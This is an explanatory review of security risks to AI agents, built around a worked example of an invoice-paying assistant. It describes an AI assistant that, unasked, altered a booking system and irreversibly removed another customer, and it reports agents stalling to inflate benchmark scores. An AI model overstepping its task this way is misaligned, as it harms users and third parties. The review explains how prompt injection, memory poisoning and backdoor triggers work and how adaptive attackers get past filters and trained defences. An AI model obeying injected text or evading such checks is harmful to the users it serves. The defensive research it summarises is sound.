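# Security Risks of AI Agents: Adversarial Attacks and Deliberately Backdoored Models

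## How an AI agent can be turned against its user

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as sending email, running commands or making payments. When a chatbot built on a language model gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent may make a bad payment before the user can stop it.

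Organisations already run agents in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and one of their concerns is that an outsider can take over an agent and use its access. The outsider might plant text in material that the agent will read (prompt injection), or someone might tamper with the model before the agent starts work so that it misbehaves when a hidden condition holds (a backdoor).

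### The parts of an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that sends the model a prompt, carries out any tool request in the reply, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. NIST (2025) describes this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The Australian-led guidance also lists outside data sources, memory, planning and privileges (what the agent's account may do) as parts of an agent system.

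Suppose a building firm sets up an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent has tools for opening the accounts mailbox, searching purchase orders and making bank transfers. Its permissions cover any payment under £10,000, and its memory holds notes on suppliers from earlier weeks. On Monday the accounts manager asks it to pay whatever is due.

The scaffolding sends the model that request along with a description of each tool. The model responds with a request to open the mailbox. The scaffolding opens it and adds the invoices to the prompt, and the model then requests the matching orders. Some rounds later, the model requests a transfer, giving an amount and an account number. Only the scaffolding contacts the bank, and it would have sent any other transfer under the limit in the same way.

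An agent's permissions therefore limit the damage an attacker can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner gave it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviewed that access only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. These actions look legitimate in the audit log because a trusted agent carried them out.

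### Why discretion makes an agent hard to guard

The accounts manager left the assistant to decide which invoices to pay, in what order, and what to do about a supplier whose bank details have changed since last month. These are discretionary actions, which an agent chooses in pursuit of a task without the user having specified them. Agents are useful largely because they can take such actions.

The firm also loses an easy check. A payroll program has a fixed list of correct actions, so a monitor can raise an alarm at anything off the list. Nobody can write such a list for the assistant, because a payment to a new account might be theft or the correct response to a supplier changing banks.

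*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack that relies on a false claim without also blocking some legitimate requests. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent ignores all such statements, it will refuse refunds that the head did approve, but if it accepts them, anyone can get a refund by writing one. The argument depends heavily on the premise that the agent cannot check the claim. A record of approvals that the sender cannot edit would make checking possible, as would a phone call. Where the message is the only evidence, the argument looks hard to refute.

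They also tested discretion more directly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by a single clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply. The other version made no such claim, though it might mention that an automated reply would be fine. They then gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, a tool for sending email and a user who wanted only a summary. The model should not have replied to any of the emails, but it did so in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. The false claim added only about four percentage points because the model was already bad at judging how far its task extended. Newer models may do better.

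Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector of injected text, separated the emails with the false claim from the others about as well as chance. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the detectors were given the email but not the user's request, which made the claim false.

### Prompt injection: text that the agent reads

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the office assistant, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the full text of the invoices. Developers can label these parts, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will give a sentence in a supplier's invoice less weight than the manager's request.

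Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. SQL is a language for querying databases, and attackers once typed SQL commands into web forms that expected a name or an address, and the database ran them. Programmers responded with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database as data that it never runs. David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to rank its developer's instructions above text from elsewhere. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that this training reduces the risk without removing it, and that researchers have tested it mainly on standalone models and rarely on working agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that a clean separation between instructions and data is the right goal, because an agent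 that let nothing in an email affect its actions could not act on a genuine approval sent by email.

Prompt injection exploits the shared sequence with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. The researcher Simon Willison proposed the name that September. At that stage people mostly pictured direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types to the model to make it break its rules or reveal its developer's hidden instructions.

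*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will later read for someone else, so the attacker never needs to open the application. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and purpose-built test applications. In one demonstration, text on a web page that the user had open was enough to steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal.

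Direct and indirect injection also have different victims. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's user, and the harm tends to fall on the firm that runs the system or on third parties. In indirect injection, according to NIST's taxonomy, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user.

At the building firm, the indirect attacker could be anyone able to get an invoice into the accounts mailbox, such as a fraudster posing as a supplier or someone who has broken into a real supplier's email. The attacker needs no password at the firm and no skill in machine learning. NIST calls this access "resource control", meaning control over documents or pages that a model will take in while it runs. The attacker sends the invoice after the firm has put the assistant to work. When the assistant opens the mailbox, the model receives the attacker's text in the same sequence as the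 manager's request. If the model follows that text, the next transfer goes to the attacker, even though the manager typed nothing unusual.

The theft can happen long after the invoice arrives. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of published attacks on agents, stresses that an attack can be planted in one part of a system and activated much later in another. If the assistant copies the attacker's text from the invoice into its notes on suppliers, that text can influence a payment weeks later.

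An attacker doesn't always need to plant an instruction. If the only thing wrong with an invoice is a false account number, the assistant follows its plan (read, match, pay) but sends the money to the wrong place. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work over many requests, treats this as an attack on the flow of data, distinct from one that changes which tools the agent uses. Jeong and Xing (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a related attack in which false data passes for data that the agent trusts, such as a record of where a message came from. They count it as a second form of indirect prompt injection. That label is a slight stretch, since swindlers fooled human clerks with false account numbers long before agents existed, but a defence that looks only for stray instructions will miss this kind of attack.

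### Backdoors: tampering with the model

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Training sets these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. In one common method, described in NIST's taxonomy, developers first train the model on examples of good answers and then reward it for the kinds of outputs people prefer.

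Several organisations may contribute to a single agent. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Another company may train such a model further for bookkeeping, and a third may build an agent on top of it. The building firm at the end of the chain sees a file of numbers, which nobody can check for hidden faults by reading it, as they might with source code.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into the weights and that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is the trigger: a phrase, a date or some feature of the setting. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on detecting backdoors, give the definition in mathematical form. Write *x* for the model's input, *y* for its output and *T* for the trigger. A backdoored model then behaves as follows:

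- if *x* contains *T*, the probability of each output is *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*), the target behaviour, which is usually malicious;
- if *x* does not contain *T*, it is *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*), the baseline behaviour.

The same set of weights produces both behaviors. Under this definition, the condition applies to the input, so a date works as a trigger only if it appears in what the model reads. An assistant that handles invoices reads dates all day. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such models "sleeper agents", a term from earlier work that can mislead because the model need not have any tools.

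A backdoor can get into a model in more than one way. An attacker who controls the whole training process can upload the finished model to a public repository. An attacker with less control can put harmful documents on the web, where a developer may unknowingly collect them for training. This is called data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to training data to change what the model learns.

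Suppose the building firm's assistant runs on an open-weight model that a stranger adapted for bookkeeping and posted online. The attacker might be that stranger, an employee of the company that first trained the model, or someone who supplied tainted examples to either of them. The attacker must be able to influence the training data or the weights, but needs no access to the building firm. They act before the firm installs the model, possibly a year before, and may never have heard of the firm. For months the assistant pays every invoice correctly, as it did in any trial run without the hidden trigger. Then an invoice contains the trigger, and the assistant sends the payment to the wrong account. The attacker may have sent that invoice, or may have chosen a trigger that turns up sooner or later in ordinary business.

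Planting a backdoor in a model is harder than sending an invoice with hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that prompt injection takes less skill and money than a backdoor, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. They expected these low requirements to attract attackers.

The two attacks can look the same to the accounts office, because an invoice that triggers a backdoor arrives in the same mailbox as one that carries an injection, and the resulting bank statement may be identical. They differ in whether the attack depends on someone having altered the model beforehand. Truong-Le and colleagues, who sorted 284 attacks into eight classes, apply much the same rule. They classify an incident as a backdoor attack when an implanted trigger sets it off, even if the harm then comes through a tool. They put "memory poisoning", despite its name, in a different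 class because it plants false material in an agent's stored notes without changing the model's weights.

### Mistakes, and users who ask for harm

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia that was asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had approved neither action. Security agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that a system achieves its goal as literally stated, but in a way its owner would have forbidden. NIST's request lists it as a separate risk from hostile data and planted backdoors.

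The building firm could also lose money through an ordinary mistake. Told to clear the backlog by Friday, the assistant might pay one invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. The firm would lose money just as it would in a small fraud, but an attacker who fails can rewrite the invoice and try again. The assistant's error rate on honest invoices is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker will eventually succeed.

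An assistant that causes harm because its user wants it to has not been turned against that user. This would be the case if the accounts manager owned a shell company and told the assistant to pay it. Researchers usually call this misuse. NIST's taxonomy puts it in a separate category, which covers attempts to get around the limits set by a system's owner. NIST's later request on agent security excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

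Direct prompt injection closely resembles misuse, because in both the attacker gives the agent its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to have the logs cleared. Such a check would have protected the logs, but it would not stop an attack through a doctored invoice, because the manager who asked the assistant to pay the bills was authorized to ask.

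## How resistance is measured with fixed sets of attacks

Suppose the building firm wants to know how easily a doctored invoice could fool its assistant. It could build a copy of its office with a fake mailbox, fake purchase orders and a fake bank. It could then give the assistant an ordinary job, hide an attacker's text in one of the invoices, and check where the money went. An agent security benchmark runs hundreds of tests like this one, giving every agent the same jobs and usually the same attacks so that researchers can compare the results.

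### The parts of a benchmark

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. It simulates an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In each of these four workplaces, the agent uses tools to read and change data, such as the emails in an inbox or the balance of an account. The benchmark includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Placeholders in the simulated data mark where the hostile text goes. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gave 629 test cases. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

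After each run, one short program inspects the state to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Several later benchmarks still use language models because open-ended work is hard to score with code.

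Researchers usually report three numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task although the hostile text is present.

Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case towards it only if the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. In *SecOPD*, an agent that pays the right bill and then pays the attacker counts towards both utility under attack and attack success. Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try independently works with probability *p*, at least one of three works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so a 10% success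 rate for one try becomes 27% for three against the same agent.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

The table below shows invented results for three assistants that the building firm might try. The test pairs each of ten ordinary tasks with each of five attacker goals, which makes 50 attacked cases.

| Invented assistant | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
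| Follows any instruction it reads | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Checks invoices against orders | 8 of 10 (80%) | 37 of 50 (74%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Never opens the mailbox | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

On attack success alone, the assistant that never opens the mailbox comes first, though the firm would have no use for it.

A model can have a low attack success rate partly because it is bad at completing tasks. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks on Cohere's Command R+ succeeded in only 1% of cases, but the model completed just 25% of ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 48% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries to follow the injected instructions.

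Caution, like weakness, can make an agent look resistant to attacks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo under the default prompt. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent often put off financial actions when the user had left details open. They then told it in the prompt that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Nobody in a simulation can answer such questions, so this change makes the test of the model cleaner, but it also removes a safeguard. At the building firm, an assistant should stop to ask about a changed account number.

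### A simulated shop

AgentDojo specifies both the workplaces and where hostile text appears in them, and some of these choices were unrealistic. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the hostile text had replaced information the agent needed, such as the contents of the bill it was meant to pay. No agent could complete those tasks, however well it resisted the attack. Most benchmarks published in 2026 are designed to give the attacker only the access a real outsider would have.

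*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, which runs browser agents in a working copy of an online shop. It applies 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, giving 264 cases. The researchers ran each case three times on each of four combinations of agent software (NanoBrowser or BrowserUse) and model (GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded), for 3,168 runs in all. Nine of the templates inject instructions directly into the user's request. The other 13, which account for 1,872 runs, test indirect injection, where the attacker can write only what an ordinary participant could, namely reviews, ratings and sellers' product details.

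Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the combination of model and scaffolding. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the rate by 27 percentage points with NanoBrowser, but by less than one point with BrowserUse. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and its scaffolding, so a buyer cannot infer it from the model alone.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how often an attacked agent strayed from the user's task. Attacks that harmed the user, for example by disclosing personal details or inducing a purchase, succeeded about half the time, yet the agent strayed from its task in fewer than 19% of those runs. A shopper who checked only whether the order had arrived would therefore miss most of these attacks.

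Agents sometimes failed before they reached the hostile text, which lowered the measured attack success rates. One shopping attack on BrowserUse succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started from the shop's homepage and 97.2% of the time when it started at the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues infer that their figures are a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents. That holds only if such agents are no better at recognising an attack. The rates also contain some noise, because GPT-5 judged whether attacks succeeded and its verdicts matched those of human annotators about 91% of the time.

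### Live accounts under the testers' control

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) used real services rather than simulated ones. They installed OpenClaw, an agent with access to a machine's files and its user's accounts, on a rented server. They connected it to working email and chat accounts that they controlled, and to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. A simulation can record that an agent tried to send an email, but it may not show whether the account had permission or whether the message arrived.

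The benchmark has 169 cases across seven channels, with attack goals such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or turning off the firewall. A language model judged the outcomes, and where an attack should have left a trace, the team checked sent mail, transaction records and changed settings. The table gives the attack success rates, with the three chat services combined.

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Links to code repositories (4) | Web tutorial (50) | All cases (169) |
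|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

The total success rates, from 10.7% to 29.6%, depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Every group chat attack succeeded against every model, and Zhao and colleagues traced at least part of the cause to OpenClaw's code. When OpenClaw passed group messages to the model, it gave them the same label as the user's messages, whoever had sent them, while it labelled the contents of emails and files as tool results. Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without that channel, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 would be 3 in 154, or about 2%, while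 the rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro would still be about 23%. The repository column covers only four cases per model, too few to estimate a rate.

The same team then tested a defence with two layers. A text filter looks for known patterns of injected instructions before the model reads the material. Separate software then compares each tool request with fixed rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. The researchers added seven rules for their own setup, covering resources such as the wallet's credentials. With this defence, the attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the software held eight of 899 tool calls for review (0.89%) and blocked one (0.11%).

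Those are good results, but the team wrote the rules knowing which attacks to stop and tested the defence on only one model. The seven custom rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, so a firm with more to protect would probably see more interruptions. The test also counts a request held for review as a stopped attack, though a busy accounts manager might approve it. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 169 independent tries would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%.

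*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that type commands into a terminal. It ran 19 models, some of them small or several years old, on 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language-model judge, which counted a run as compromised if the hostile text influenced the agent's actions, and 15.4% according to automatic checks, which looked for concrete evidence that the attack had worked. Individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% on the judge's count.

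### Training a model to rank instructions

Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to compare defences. One defence is to train the model to weight instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which ranks the system message from the model's provider highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns.

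They define the ranking as a procedure. Start with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and take the sources in order of rank. If source *i* asks for responses in the set *C*ᵢ, then:

- where *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ overlap, *B*ᵢ is the overlap, so the model follows the new instruction within the limits already set;
- where they do not overlap, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, so the model ignores the new instruction.

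Under this rule, an invoice cannot override a manager's instruction to the assistant to pay only accounts already on file. But if the manager said only "pay whatever is due", a new account number on the invoice doesn't conflict with that instruction, so the rule permits the payment. The ranking therefore offers less protection when the user gives the agent more discretion.

To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a requirement, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program can check whether the response meets it. A second language model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini, the model being trained, break the requirement, and revised them after seeing its responses. Training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for meeting the requirement. Across 16 tests, the share of responses that met the requirement rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.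 Most of those tests involve a conflict between a user's message and a system or developer message, and use no tools. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents, the score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

The trained model did as well as before on science questions and slightly better on mathematics. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Such training can easily reward refusal. When the team left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals in a side experiment, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the helpfulness score dropped from 0.773 to 0.613, so choosing by robustness alone would have favoured the less helpful model.

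Even after this kind of training, a model may overlook an instruction, misjudge which of two instructions ranks higher, or reason correctly and still produce the wrong response, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026).

### Marking and filtering what the agent reads

Other defences change the model's input rather than the model itself. Marking puts special symbols around text from outside and tells the model not to obey anything between them. A related method repeats the user's request after every tool result. Filters are usually small, separate models that classify incoming text as safe or hostile and remove or block what they flag.

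Early results suggested that filters make agents less useful. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that a detector sharply cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that GPT-4o's utility under attack in AgentDojo was 61% with no defence, 66% with marking, 70% with the repeated request and 32% with a detector.

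AgentDojo is a fairly easy test for filters, because its outside text rarely contains an instruction that the agent ought to follow. Real web pages contain many, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attacked cases. Every task depends on at least one helpful instruction from outside, and the agent cannot plan all its steps in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. The table gives the AgentDyn results for GPT-4o; ProtectAI, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are filters.

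| Defence on GPT-4o | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeated request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Marking | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard make the agent nearly as useless as the invented assistant that never opens the mailbox. Prompt Guard 2 does little harm when there is no attack. When it detects one, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed, and it still misses many attacks. Marking and repetition do little harm here but also provide little protection.

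AgentDyn is a harsh test for filters because the agent encounters a helpful instruction in every task. But the loss of utility is also large on AgentDojo, where *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model tested. The building firm's loss would depend on how often its suppliers' emails contain legitimate requests, which is probably often.

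Li and colleagues found a better balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks in Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in outside data. It completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 10% for the original Llama, and attacks on it succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the original. Attacks on the original probably failed often in large part because it struggled to finish any task, including an attacker's, so the gain in resistance may be larger than 2.9 percentage points.

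Simple warnings in the agent's standing instructions can also help. On a subset of INFUSE cases with high attack success, Nguyen and colleagues used such warnings to cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though the effect on ordinary work varied between models. With filters designed for chatbots, the rate was still about 44%. Combining defences is not always worthwhile. When Guo and colleagues added measures such as repeated instructions to their trained model, any small gain in robustness came with a larger loss of capability, and some additions made both worse.

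### What a fixed set misses

Fixed attacks become less effective over time. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in about half of cases in 2024. Two years later, Ma and colleagues found that it worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases with no added defence. Any filter tested on that model with this attack would appear to stop nearly every attempt, even if it did nothing.

Some of the improvement may come from developers training models on the test's attacks. AgentDojo's attack texts are public, and Li and colleagues think it likely that newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were trained on the standard one. They give no direct evidence, but they based their main comparison on older models for this reason. A model that has learned to recognise one wording may have learned little about injections in general. In the original AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o, success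 rates for the same attacker goals ranged from under 4% to roughly 50%, depending on how the attack was worded.

Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's goals. Many benchmarks use goals that have nothing to do with the user's task, and an agent may resist these merely because they look out of place. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks whose results closely resemble a correct answer, such as an event announcement that is accurate except for the starting time. The attacker had three tries per case. On language tasks such as summarising and answering questions, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks with unrelated goals on all seven models, by 9 to 36 percentage points. For Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The attacks were written with knowledge of the correct answer, which a real outsider might lack, and a wrong starting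 time does less harm than a theft. For an assistant that pays invoices, though, changing only the account number would be enough to steal a payment.

StakeBench's results support the same conclusion. Attempts to steer the agent to a different product succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when that product was in the category the user wanted, and in 28% to 31% when it was in another category.

An average over a fixed list of tasks can also hide where an agent is weakest. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups with more precise requests. A firm that gives its agent wide discretion should therefore expect attacks to succeed more often than the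 average.

Finally, the attacks in a fixed set do not change when a defence stops them. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is "extremely easy" to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and said they did not intend AgentDojo as a static test. For example, PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but when Ma and colleagues rewrote the attacks in response to earlier failures, 28% succeeded.

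## What happens when attackers adapt

A fraudster whose doctored invoice fails can send a different one. If anyone can download the building firm's filter, the fraudster can also run their own copy and rewrite the invoice until it gets through. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or revised to target a particular model or defence.

Security engineers routinely plan for attackers who adapt. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. This assumption especially suits language models, because an attacker can phrase the same demand in endlessly many ways and needs only one of them to work. No test can cover every phrasing, so when a test finds no successful attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to find one.

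*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke published defences. Language-model researchers had nonetheless gone back to testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, therefore attacked each of 12 published defences afresh.

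### Twelve defences retested

Three of the defences change the wording of the prompt, three train the model, four filter text, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot see. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

In each new attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored their effect on the defended system, kept the best and revised them. Depending on the test, the attacker was a program that calculated changes from the model's internals, a model that learned from rewards, a language model that rewrote earlier attempts, or a person. Nasr and colleagues used the rewriting language model for most of the agent tests. They gave it up to 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases and counted a case as broken if any try achieved the attacker's goal. The table compares the results with those of AgentDojo's standard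 attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
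| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, yet the adaptive attack broke three-quarters of the undefended cases. (The Protect AI row leaves out some attacker goals, so its 81% does not mean that the filter made matters worse.)

The remaining defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, the Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but an attacking model learned to get past it and make the defended model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against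 Circuit Breakers, both of which are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content.

Results for the MELON defence show most clearly how much attackers gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded in 76% of cases, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%.

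Some of the increase in the table comes from persistence alone, since the adaptive attacker had hundreds of tries. But it rarely needed them all, and a fraudster could make the typical number by hand. In the cases it broke, it first succeeded after a median of 13 to 46 tries on Gemini, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini.

Some defences still helped. On GPT-5 Mini, marking cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, a large difference even with only 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard also held up better than the other filters, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

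The attacking program had the advantage of seeing each filter's confidence score after every try. The building firm would not send a fraudster these scores, but the fraudster could get them by running private copies of every filter except Model Armor, the only proprietary one of the four. The team left out agent designs that fix the plan before reading any outside text, because their structure prevents most of the chosen attacks from succeeding.

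Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of model, task and defence and together broke all of them. The program attacked 29 of the same combinations and broke 69%, but this compares a crowd's combined results with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two scored below the program. Automated attackers have since improved. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described a model that the company trained specifically to find such weaknesses.

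### An email assistant with known defences

Microsoft researchers and their partners had already designed a contest for attackers who know which defences they face. In LLMail-Inject, participants emailed a simulated office assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The assistant ran on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, which are both small and now old.

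The organisers told participants which defences were in place and pointed them to published descriptions. They withheld the system prompt and the exact name of the email tool, and participants could not read the assistant's replies. After each try, participants learned only which stages their email had passed. Someone attacking a real company would probably know about this much or less.

A successful email had to pass several stages, and the first phase shows how many fell at each:

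- Of about 371,000 emails, the assistant's search retrieved 362,000.
- About 180,000 of those escaped detection.
- About 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant call the email tool.
- About 3,000 of them, under 1% of the total, produced the right message to the right address.

Emails that the defences caught hijacked the model much more often than those they missed. About 19% of the detected emails triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Wording that makes an attack harder to detect apparently also makes it less effective, so a detector can help even when many emails get past it.

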